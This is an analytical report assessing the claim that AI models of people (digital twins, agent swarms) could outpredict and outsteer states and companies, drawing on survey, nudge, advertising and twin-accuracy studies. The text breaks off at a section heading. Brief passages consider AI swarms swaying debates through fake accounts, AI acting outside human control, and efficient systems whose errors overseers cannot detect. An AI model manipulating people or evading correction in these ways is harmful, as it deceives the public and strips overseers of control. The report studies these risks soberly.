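# Whether AI could understand people better than states and companies do, and when that should cause concern

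## The argument and how understanding people is measured

States and companies hold power partly because they can predict and steer large numbers of people. A tax authority estimates who will pay late and sends those people a reminder. A retailer estimates who would come back without a discount and offers the discount only to other customers. In this report, an institution is a state body or company that collects data on people and acts on predictions about them. The institutional baseline is the accuracy and influence that institutions achieve with their usual methods, such as surveys, records of past behaviour and trials on customers.

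Some writers on AI risk argue that AI will understand people better than states and companies do, and that the danger starts when it does. Writers on AI risk more often expect the danger to start with a general superintelligence, a system that outperforms every human at every intellectual task. If the argument is right, there is reason for concern earlier, once AI has a narrower ability that researchers can already test.

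### Models, agents and swarms

The AI systems in question are mostly language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and its developers then train it further to answer questions and take actions. Much of the text consists of people describing what they believe, buy, fear and regret, so a model that gets good at predicting it also learns patterns in how people respond to things.

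Researchers use those regularities by having a model answer a survey as, say, a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio. Language models that answer surveys in place of people are called synthetic respondents or silicon samples. A digital twin is a model that is given data on one real person, such as an interview or several hundred earlier answers, and is asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

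An agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps, using memory and tools such as a web browser. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), distinguishes agents that carry out tasks from agents that simulate people. The simulations are meant to answer "what if" questions, such as how the public would react to a new health message or an economic shock.

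A swarm is a group of AI agents run together. Its operators may use it to simulate a population, do research, or try to influence real people by writing to them and posting among them. These uses need separate evidence, because a swarm can use simulated voters to reproduce a poll perfectly without being able to persuade anyone, and it might sway a debate through fake accounts without predicting what any one reader will do.

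### The premises

In its simplest form the argument has five steps:

1. Institutions draw power from models of people.
2. AI models of people will become better than the models institutions have.
3. Swarms will widen the gap.
4. Limits on scaling, that is, on improving AI with more computing power and data, will not stop progress before AI passes the institutional baseline.
5. The crossing point, where AI passes that baseline, is therefore a reason for concern, with or without a general superintelligence.

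Hardly anyone would deny premise 1 outright. The dispute is about how much of an institution's power comes from prediction and how much from law, money and force. If institutions predict people poorly but govern well enough anyway, a machine could easily make better predictions and gain little power from them. The relevant evidence is the measured accuracy of tools such as credit scores and opinion polls, and the measured effects of advertising and political campaigns. Some proponents add that institutions already steer people with secret methods, so the baseline AI has to beat would be higher than published research shows.

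Testing premise 2 requires comparing an institution's usual method with an AI model on the same people and the same questions. Published studies often compare the model with something else. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), for example, showed two life stories at a time to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and to a sample of Americans chosen to resemble the population, and asked each which life they would rather have. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can achieve this by learning only which choices are popular, which any pollster can also find out. Suppose 70% of people prefer story A. Two people picked at random then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while a system that always names the more popular story agrees with 70% of people. The result is good evidence that language models learn common tastes at low cost,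 but it doesn't show whether they understand people better than institutions do. It is also unknown how predictable people are. If existing methods already capture most of what anyone could predict, AI has little room to do better.

Premise 3 depends on what happens when an operator uses many models instead of one. Averaging many forecasts removes errors that differ from forecast to forecast, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A fair test gives the single model as much computing power as the swarm, since otherwise the gain may come from the extra computing power.

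The relevant quantity for premise 4 is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. With ten times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Shortages of chips, electricity or text could slow its growth. Effective compute could also keep growing while predictions of people barely improve, so trends in mathematics or programming tests cannot establish whether AI will get better at predicting people.

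Premise 5 doesn't follow from the other four without the further assumption that better prediction brings more influence. This isn't always true, since a weather service can predict storms without being able to influence them. The main evidence on that link comes from experiments on persuasion. The premise also requires some reason why this ability would be worse in an AI than in states and companies. *What’s the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers several. States and companies depend on humans, so they have no incentive to get rid of them. They also contain competing factions that often fail to coordinate, and rival institutions hold them in check. An advanced AI might lack some or all of these restraints.

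The person who opened that discussion also raised the awkward case of a large company that uses AI itself. Institutions can buy the models that are supposed to overtake them, which would raise the baseline along with AI and instead widen the gap between institutions and the people they model. Anyone who finds premise 5 convincing should be clear about which outcome worries them, because an AI that acts outside anyone's control and a ministry with a very good AI call for different remedies.

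### What "understanding" can mean

The claim that AI will understand people better than institutions do can refer to three abilities: predicting one person, predicting a group or the result of an experiment, and changing what people do. A system can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

Predicting one person means saying what answer that person will give or what choice they will make. Predicting a group means estimating a figure for a population, such as the share that supports a tax. Predicting an experiment means estimating a treatment effect, which is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome. Researchers measure this effect by comparing randomly assigned groups.

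Predictions about a group can be right even when predictions about its members are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If half the public answers 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half answers 6, a model that answers 4 for everybody gets the average right but every person wrong. Its output also doesn't show that the public is divided. This is an extreme case of variance collapse, the tendency of simulated people to differ from one another less than real people do.

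Changing what people do is even further from understanding them. A campaign may know with near certainty that a man will vote for its opponent whatever anyone tells him. That prediction saves the campaign the cost of a visit but doesn't help it change his vote. Conversely, a persuasive chatbot may change people's minds without any forecast of whose minds will change.

None of these abilities requires feelings or insight into people. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, writes in a 2026 commentary that a system which predicts human responses does not necessarily understand human behaviour, since its forecasts may come from sophisticated pattern-matching. He is right, and this is a serious limitation for a scientist who wants to know why people act as they do, but it matters less for the question of power. An insurer can price policies for young drivers profitably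 without any theory of why they crash. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, part of an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), takes the same practical view that if a program does something consequential, it doesn't matter whether anyone defines it as intelligent. The page lists the ability to model human psychology among the thresholds at which an AI system starts to need serious safety work.

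A lack of insight can still lead to errors. Pattern-matching works best where the future resembles the training text, and Bickley expects problems with emerging issues, fast-moving events and communities that appear little in online data. This can be tested, because a system that misses something important about people should do worse on new situations than on familiar ones.

### The measures

The basic measure for a single person is accuracy. On a yes-or-no question the prediction either matches or it doesn't. On a numerical scale, researchers usually give credit for near misses:

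accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%.

People are not perfectly consistent, so even a very good twin will miss some answers. Relative accuracy allows for this by dividing the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency when asked again. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, scored their simulations of more than 1,000 Americans this way. For example, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, report that their twins were about 72% accurate. When the people themselves answered the same questions again some weeks later, they matched their earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%. Dividing 72 by 82 gives a relative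 accuracy of about 88%.

Random guessing was about 59% accurate on the same questions, which is a relative accuracy of 72%, so the twins' 88% should be compared with 72% rather than with zero. The gap between guessing and people's own consistency was 22.5 percentage points, and the twins closed about 12.5 of them, a little over half.

Relative accuracy can also exceed 100%. Someone who says yes to a question nine times out of ten would, if asked twice, give the same answer both times 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always predicts yes would be right 90% of the time, so its relative accuracy would be about 110% (90/82). A score above 100% would mean that the model had filtered out some of the person's inconsistency, which doesn't require deep knowledge of them.

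Accuracy also has to be compared with what simpler methods achieve. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that digital twins, which are language models given information about a particular person, averaged 74.8% accuracy on new questions. The same model scored 73.4% without that information, so nearly all of the accuracy came from what it had learned about people in general.

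Correlation shows this more clearly. It runs from −1 to 1, and for a single question it measures whether the people who gave higher answers are also the people whose twins gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues found a weak average correlation of about 0.20. The figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. They compared different people on the same question, whereas Park and colleagues compared different questions for the same person and reported a much higher figure. Comparing across questions is an easier test, because almost everyone rates kindness above theft, and a model that has learned this will give answers that correlate well with anyone's.

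For groups, the simplest measure is average error in percentage points. If a model predicts 52% support for a policy and the survey result is 49%, the error is three points, and researchers average such errors over many questions. For experiments, they more often report the correlation between predicted and measured treatment effects, which shows whether the model can tell strong interventions from weak ones but not whether the predicted sizes are right. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the average error is more than two points. Something similar happened in a study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, predicted the results of 70 American experiments. As Bickley recounts, the model was often good at ranking the interventions but predicted effects about twice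 the real size. That would matter little to a campaign choosing between two slogans, but a health ministry needs accurate effect sizes to decide whether a programme is worth its cost.

Influence has to be measured separately, usually as a change in belief. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk with a chatbot or read a message, and others to a comparison group that gets nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. If the average is 58 in the first group and 54 in the comparison group, the effect is four points. A change measured minutes after a conversation may fade, and agreeing with a statement isn't the same as voting or buying something, so experiments are more informative when researchers ask again weeks later or record what people go on to do.

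### Better on average, and epistemically efficient

AI passes the institutional baseline if its errors are smaller on average than institutions' errors. Epistemic efficiency is a far more demanding standard. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines it relative to an observer and a domain. A forecaster is epistemically efficient in a domain if the observer cannot predict the direction of its errors there.

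Such a forecaster can still be wrong. In Arbital's example, nobody expects even a superintelligence to know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but no human should be able to tell beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high. The machine could follow the same reasoning as the human and would already have corrected its estimate. The nearest familiar case is the short-term price of heavily traded shares. These prices often turn out to have been wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say beforehand in which direction.

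Let x be the true value, f the machine's forecast, g a rival forecast, and I everything the observer knows, including f. The machine's forecast is better on average if E[(x − f)²] < E[(x − g)²], meaning that its expected squared error is smaller than the rival's. It is efficient if E[x − f | I] = 0, meaning that its expected error is zero given everything the observer knows. An efficient forecast is at least as good, on average, as any forecast the observer could make, but a forecast can be better on average than a rival without being efficient. Suppose an institution's turnout forecasts miss by six points, sometimes high and sometimes low, and a model's forecasts are always four points too high. The model is better on average, but it is not efficient, because anyone who has seen its record can subtract four points and get a more accurate forecast every time.

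GPT-4's forecasts of experiments fail the test in this way, because a reader who knows that the model doubles effect sizes can halve them. They also fail because human forecasters must have had information about the model's errors. Bickley notes that combining the model's forecasts with theirs gave more accurate results than either alone.

Institutions are not efficient either. Arbital notes that a company's share price commonly rises just after it abandons a mistake that many investors had recognised for years. A machine could therefore overtake institutions while still making errors that ordinary people can spot, which is all premise 2 requires. One critic, commenting on Arbital's page, doubts that efficiency matters much as a threshold, because it is sufficient for many important effects but necessary for almost none of them. Efficiency does matter for oversight, because nobody could predict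 an efficient system's errors. As long as a system's errors about people are predictable, an auditor or a rival can find and correct for them, and the people it models can learn where it goes wrong.

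## How well states and companies model people

States and companies work with simplified descriptions of people. A tax office records someone's income, address and past payments but not their temper or their plans for next year, and this is usually enough to collect the tax. The anthropologist James Scott argued that every state, democratic or not, manages a complex society by sorting it into categories. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) places his argument beside similar ones about markets and elections. A price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know about a product, and an election turns millions of opinions into a decision about who governs. These summaries are lossy, meaning they leave out detail that can't be recovered from them.

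The missing detail sometimes matters a great deal. Farrell and colleagues recount that before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the crisis was building. Institutions can still manage with summaries that leave out detail, partly because they can change people's circumstances to fit the summary. Scott's examples include permanent surnames and land registers, which made people easier to find and tax. Similarly, a state that makes employers deduct income tax from wages has little need to predict which employees would have paid it themselves.

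Farrell and colleagues class language models as lossy summaries because they condense the text they learned from. On this view, comparing AI with institutions means comparing two incomplete pictures of people, either of which can still be useful.

### From records to predictions

Suppose a phone company finds that, of the customers who complained twice and whose contracts were about to end, 30% left within three months. It will then assign a 30% risk of leaving to the next customer with the same record. Statistical models do this with hundreds of characteristics at once, but they still rely on what similar people did in the past. Surveys add opinions and intentions, which records lack, though people don't always do what they tell an interviewer. Tracking purchases, clicks and movements records what people actually do, but reveals little about their reasons.

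These methods forecast what people will do if the institution leaves them alone. To learn what would change their behaviour, the institution needs a randomised test. It can then target the people for whom the test found the largest effect.

In 2022, the American pharmacy chain CVS combined its records with a randomised trial of text messages about COVID-19 boosters. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 3.66 million patients. (A megastudy is a field experiment that tests many interventions at once on the same population.) Patients received either one of eight sets of messages or nothing. Among those who received nothing, 5.09% got a booster at CVS within 30 days. A plain reminder raised this figure by 1.0 percentage points. The most successful message raised it by 1.2 points, using the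 company's records to suggest an appointment at the same branch, weekday and time as the patient's last vaccination.

Knowing each patient's habits therefore added about 0.2 percentage points, and roughly 94% of the people who received the best message still didn't come in for a booster. The message is a weak way to steer any one person, but it produces 12,000 extra vaccinations per million patients for the price of some texts.

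### How much institutions change behaviour

More than 200 government teams around the world, often called nudge units, try to change behaviour without bans or large financial incentives. They mostly rewrite letters, simplify forms and send reminders. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the complete trial records of two of the largest units in the United States, including 126 comparable trials covering more than 23 million people. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2%. In a comparison set of 26 trials from academic journals, the average effect was 8.7 points.

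In the published version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. They estimate that researchers write up and publish trials with no significant result only about one time in ten. The journal trials were also much smaller, with 484 people in the typical treatment group, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. A journal trial of that size could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. By the usual convention, "reliably" means an 80% chance, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error was about 6.3 / 2.8 = 2.25 points. A result is statistically significant at 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, a trial of this size gets a significant positive result only when chance makes the measured effect at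 least three times as large as the true one.

The 1.4-point average probably understates what governments can do, because an agency can test several versions and keep the best one. The average also leaves out changes to defaults, such as enrolling people in a pension unless they opt out. These changes tend to have larger effects, and they work without any modelling of the people affected.

Political advertising has similarly small effects. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed every advertising experiment that campaigns ran through the company Swayable in the American elections of 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements by 51 campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, and more than 500,000 survey respondents. The average advertisement shifted voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the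 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

Those figures come from people surveyed straight after seeing an advertisement, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in real campaigns. One reason is that voters at home can ignore an advertisement. Carnes and Henderson (2025), in *Not Getting the Message on Climate*, studied a large postal campaign by a non-profit that promotes conservative solutions to climate change. They identify attention as a central obstacle for messages that have worked in surveys. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, drew on 49 field experiments with canvassing, mail and other contact, and found that the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was close to zero.

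### Whether experts can tell what will work

An institution with a good model of people should be able to predict which of its messages will succeed. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested this on professionals from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups. They first measured the effects of 172 real political messages on 21 issues, such as cancelling student debt, by showing them to randomly chosen members of a large survey sample. Then they asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Of the practitioners, 91% reported being directly involved in developing messages (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). Both the practitioners and the public did barely better than chance. The practitioners had a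 more realistic idea of how small the effects would be, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Neither experience nor expertise on the issue helped.

General theories of persuasion do little better. Hewitt and colleagues coded each advertisement for features that academics and consultants think matter, including negative tone, appeals to anger and testimonials from ordinary people. These features explained very little of the variation in the advertisements' effects, and some that were associated with stronger effects in 2018 were not in 2020.

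Behavioural scientists also struggled to predict the results of the CVS trial. One of the eight sets of messages offered a free ride to the pharmacy and back, similar to a programme the White House had backed in 2021. Milkman and colleagues asked 163 scientists with doctorates to forecast the vaccination rate under each message. The scientists expected the free ride to do best, at 11.9%, compared with 8.7% for the other reminders. The actual rate was about 6.1% with or without the ride. A sample of the public also expected the ride to do best, and forecast 25.4%. Across the eight messages, the correlation between forecasts and results was 0.24 for the scientists and −0.01 for the public.

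That correlation is based on only eight data points, and the effects of the best and worst messages differed by 0.26 percentage points, so hardly any method could have ranked them reliably in advance. The scientists' more telling mistakes were expecting a large benefit from the rides and overestimating the effect of every message by a factor of two to seven.

Other large trials tested more varied programmes. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, by Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, describes a trial of 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The programmes came from 30 scientists at 15 universities. Of these, 45% increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect after they ended. The most effective programme offered small rewards for returning after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes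 would do best. *A guide to megastudies* describes an earlier trial at Walmart pharmacies, which divided nearly 700,000 patients between 22 messages about flu vaccination and no message. The most effective message told patients that a vaccine was waiting for them. Neither experts nor laypeople had foreseen this, according to the Communication Initiative, a network that summarises research on communication.

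Experts do have some relevant knowledge. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners forecast the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, although every group overestimated them. Nudge practitioners came close when DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to estimate the average effect of a nudge unit's trials. Their median guess was 1.95 percentage points, compared with a true average of 1.4 and a median guess of 4 among all forecasters. People who see the results of many trials, including the failures, evidently learn how large effects tend to be, but predicting which intervention will work best is much harder.

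Forecasts for whole societies are weak too. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) gave teams of social scientists more than three years of monthly American data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and asked them to forecast the next twelve months. In the first round, the 86 teams' forecasts were on average no more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that next month will look like this one. They were also no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. The forecasts covered the first year of the pandemic, which may have made the task unusually hard. Teams did better when they knew the subject, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data.

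This makes professional judgement a low bar for AI, but institutions can also test their messages. After the Walmart result, researchers put the "waiting for you" wording into all eight of the CVS messages, and they didn't need to understand why it worked. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a campaign could sensibly spend more than a tenth of its media budget on testing its advertisements. An AI system that ranks messages better than a consultant has therefore beaten only the weaker of the two methods. To match what institutions can already do, it would have to rank messages as well as a randomised test on thousands of people, or nearly as well at a much lower price.

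### Targeting and Cambridge Analytica

Targeting can mean choosing whom to contact or choosing what to tell each person, and the CVS trial supports only the first. Reminders without the ride raised vaccination by about 1.5 points among older patients and among those who had already had a booster, compared with about 1.1 points overall. But a message that did well in one group usually did well in the others. Across 16 groups, which differed in age, sex, insurance and vaccination history, the average correlation between the messages' effects was 0.72. When effects are this similar across groups, a company gains more by finding one good message than by matching messages to people. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford likewise advises political campaigns to worry about persuading everyone before fine-tuning for small groups.

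Choosing whom to contact matters more when each contact is expensive. Texts cost almost nothing, so CVS had little reason to leave anyone out. A campaign that sends volunteers to people's doors has more reason to be selective. The exceptions to Kalla and Broockman's near-zero average include campaigns that first tested which voters they could persuade and then looked for similar ones.

The best-known case of targeting is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained personal data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it. The firm worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and advertised that it could fit political messages to each voter's personality. Investigators established that it had seriously misused data, but not that its method worked. Britain's data protection regulator examined the firm's seized files and reported in 2020 that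 most of its techniques were standard and that some of its staff doubted their accuracy. Nobody has published a controlled measurement of how the firm's advertisements affected votes, so the case is poor evidence either that the method was strong or that it was useless.

### The argument that the best methods are secret

Some writers on AI risk believe that all this evidence leaves out the institutions that matter. In a 2023 version of the argument, technology platforms and intelligence agencies already have powerful ways of steering people, which they keep secret. Platforms record how fast billions of users scroll past each post and what brings them back. Tiny differences in reaction that mean nothing for one person form patterns when a company combines data from many users. The platform can then run a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries many options and shows the successful ones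 more often. This can find combinations of posts that push people in a chosen direction, even if nobody understands why they work.

The argument also includes an explanation of why so much online propaganda looks clumsy. Users who notice manipulation tend to leave, so an algorithm that rewards continued use will drop the obvious methods and keep the subtle ones. Governments compete in information warfare, and they can hire people from technology companies or pressure those companies. The same author estimated that these methods become ten times as effective every four years, but gave no measurements to support this.

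Readers who replied to these posts were mostly unconvinced that anyone had such methods. One objection is that engineering on real people is hard. A system that optimises an easily measured quantity, such as time spent on a site, tends to deliver that quantity rather than the political change its operator wants. The author partly agreed, conceding that agencies cannot employ many psychologists without risking a leak, and that rivals can plant false data, which might defeat even the large companies. Critics also asked why Trump won in 2016 if Silicon Valley, with so many left-leaning staff, could steer opinion at will. Twitter's internal workings became unusually visible when it changed owners, and they looked crude. The main dispute was over how strictly to moderate the left and the right.

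One reader thought the debate about secret methods was unnecessary. Demagogues have used simple, repetitive and emotional messages on mass audiences for a century, and AI could add individual attention at low cost. This prediction can be true even if no agency has a secret technique today.

The advertising archive gives a rough idea of how much a blind search could achieve. In the 2020 presidential race, the true effects of advertisements averaged 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 advertisements would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 1.8 points (0.8 + 3.2 × 0.3). The best of a million would reach about 2.3 points. Trying a thousand times as many advertisements therefore adds only half a point, even assuming that the search identifies the best one without error. To do much better, a platform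 would need a different kind of method, such as controlling what someone sees every day for years. Platforms have that control, and experiments with single advertisements cannot rule out a large cumulative effect.

There is also some evidence from two archives that used to be private, both of which show modest effects. Before DellaVigna and Linos gained access, 87% of the nudge units' trials had not appeared in any paper, and the campaigns' tests at Swayable were confidential. This is evidence against the idea that institutions in general know far more than they publish. It is weaker evidence against a secret programme at an intelligence agency, which would be unlikely to give economists access to its files.

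Better evidence would come from inside the platforms. A company could exempt a random group of users from its usual ranking of posts and let outside researchers compare their opinions and votes with everyone else's a year later, provided all results become public. To prove its ability, an institution could register sealed predictions of how people will respond to certain material and have someone else run the trial. Leaked documents would also help if they contained results with a comparison group. Without such evidence, the claim that institutions have large hidden abilities is very hard to refute, because its supporters can take both visible failures and the absence of leaks as signs of good concealment. Such abilities are possible, but the measured effects give little reason to expect them.

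### Institutions are adopting AI

The baseline is also changing, because institutions have started to buy AI models of people. Simile, a company in Palo Alto that builds digital twins of consumers, is the largest of the new suppliers. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors valued it at $2 billion in July 2026, less than six months after it had raised an earlier $100 million. Its clients include the consultancy Deloitte, the finance app Wealthfront, and CVS, which used 400,000 twins in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile says it aims to model all eight billion people on Earth.

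Simile reports accuracy of 85% to 99%, based on its own figures, which mean little without knowing what guessing would score on the same questions. One of its founders, Joon Sung Park, led the interview-based simulations of more than 1,000 Americans, so outsiders can inspect the research behind the product more easily than the product itself.

A competitor, Aaru, quickly builds simulated populations from public and licensed data, without long interviews. Huxiu's Chinese article *AI开始预测人类* ("AI begins to predict humans", 2026) puts Aaru's value at close to $1 billion and lists McDonald's and the accounting firm EY among its customers. Aaru reportedly reproduced a complex EY survey in a day, with results close to the original, but it got the 2024 American presidential election wrong. The article notes that reproducing the past is not the same as predicting the future, and that the industry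 has no common standard for checking accuracy. One wrong election forecast reveals very little about a method, so it does not show how AI forecasts compare with those of pollsters.

States are interested as well. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe a system that follows social media, builds profiles of individuals and writes posts tailored to them. They also indicate that the company had collected data on members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such a network. Documents like these can show what a company built or hoped to sell, but only a controlled comparison could show whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

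None of these customers has published a trial in which AI twins beat its previous methods, so the money is evidence of demand but not yet of accuracy. Still, anyone comparing AI with institutions now has to specify whether the institution itself uses AI. In 2022, CVS had patient records, text messages and a randomised trial. By the end of 2025, it also had 400,000 simulated patients.

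## How AI predicts a particular person

The idea that Cambridge Analytica sold to political campaigns came from published psychology. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that a simple statistical model could infer private traits, including political views and personality, from what volunteers had liked on Facebook. A 2015 follow-up found that estimates based on likes matched people's own answers to a personality test better than their friends' judgements did (a correlation of 0.56 versus 0.49). Such a model needs data from thousands of people who have shared their likes and taken the test, and it can estimate only what the test measures.

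Language models are less restricted because they can use almost any text about a person and can predict answers to questions that nobody has yet asked a large sample. To make predictions about an individual, researchers either put that person's data into the prompt or train the model on records of many people's behavior.

### Putting a person's data in the prompt

Park and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life story and their views on society, and followed up on what they said. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. To build a twin, the researchers put a person's interview transcript, their survey answers or both into the prompt of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model,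 and told it to answer as that person. They kept the answers it had to predict out of the prompt, and dropped test questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. Two weeks later, the participants answered everything again, which showed how consistent their answers were.

The model is the same for everyone, so only the text in the prompt distinguishes one twin from another. The interview contains an explicit answer to about one survey question in ten and indirect evidence for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. For the remaining half of the questions, the model relies almost entirely on what it has learned about people in general.

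The table shows how often each method picked the exact answer the person gave in the General Social Survey. The last column shows how much each method closes the gap between the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone and people's consistency in repeating their own answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
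| Claude with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Conventional model trained on survey answers | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| Smaller language model trained on interviews and surveys | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics raised accuracy by about one percentage point, while the interview raised it by ten. Most of that gain didn't require two hours of conversation. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so the model relied mainly on the facts people reported rather than how they spoke.

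The twins were much worse at predicting choices in economic games, such as how much money a player would share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with the interview and survey answers were off by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for assuming that everyone makes the average choice. When people played again, their choices differed from their first ones by only 0.21. The twins tended to predict whatever would earn a player the most money, even when given more personal data. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, this is a serious weakness for institutions, which mostly want to predict what people will do.

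### Why a high score can miss the person

Suppose a third of people answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, a third answer 5 and a third answer 6. A twin that always answers 5 is off by two-thirds of a point on average, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.67/6, or 89%. If people asked again match their own earlier answers with 92% accuracy, the twin's relative accuracy is 89/92, or 97%. But every person's twin gives the same answer, so nobody could use the twins to tell one person from another.

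A person's answer to a question is y = m + d, where m is the average answer and d is that person's departure from it. Everything distinctive about the person is in d. When most people's departures are small, a model that predicts m for everyone gets a high score, and relative accuracy doesn't show which part a model got right.

Twin-2K-500 made it possible to test this on public data. Toubia and colleagues surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves in early 2025, asking 500 questions about personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and much else. The survey took each person almost two and a half hours. The researchers used most of the answers to build the twins and kept back the rest, which came from classic experiments on judgement and a study of what people would buy at different prices. They tried a dozen combinations of models, formats and instructions, and accuracy stayed between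 68% and 72%.

Some of the errors were the same for nearly every twin. When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54, whether or not the person they modeled knew it. Another question was whether to take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. In both cases the model gave the answer it treated as right, and 500 facts about the person made hardly any difference.

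Several of the same researchers then invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Peng and colleagues, whose paper compares digital twins to funhouse mirrors, found that the full twins were 74.8% accurate. Twins given only 14 demographic facts were 74.6% accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. On average, the full twins' answers differed from the demographic twins' answers by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and from the real people's answers by 0.25.

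The additional answers did help tell people apart. Without any personal data, the average correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.08. Demographics raised it to 0.145, and the full set of answers to 0.197. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. For example, two people with similar demographics might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If the demographic twins answer 3 for both, and the full twins answer 3 and 5, every twin is one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

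A company choosing whom to contact needs to rank people in the right order. A correlation of 0.2 is weak, accounting for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.2²), but it can still be useful across many people. If scores follow a normal distribution and a company picks the 10% of people whose twins score highest, those people's own scores will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean (0.2 × 1.75). With demographics alone, the figure would be about 0.25. The company would gain something from using the twins, though it would still be wrong about many individuals.

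Peng and colleagues used models from 2025, and none of the several others tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, raised the correlation above 0.23. Park and colleagues' newer results are more favourable. They repeated one of the funhouse-mirror tests on 200 of their participants, comparing each twin with the real person and with a generic version of the model that had no information about anyone. Demographic twins agreed with the generic version on 75% of questions and with the person on 61%. Twins with the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic version on 64% and with the person on 73%, so they had picked up a good deal that was specific to the person.

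The better model may explain part of the improvement, but the questions were also easier. The interview covers a person's views on religion and family, which predict their other answers in the General Social Survey better than their reactions to an unfamiliar experiment. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, found a similar pattern among prominent AI researchers. They asked language models to approach a new research topic as a particular researcher would, and had another model rate the results from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, scored 3.03 for matching the researcher's basic premises without any of their papers, 3.02 with their papers on earlier topics, and 3.55 with their papers on the new topic. An AI judge is an imperfect measure, but these results suggest that personal data help most when they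 are closely related to the question.

### Training a model on behaviour: Centaur

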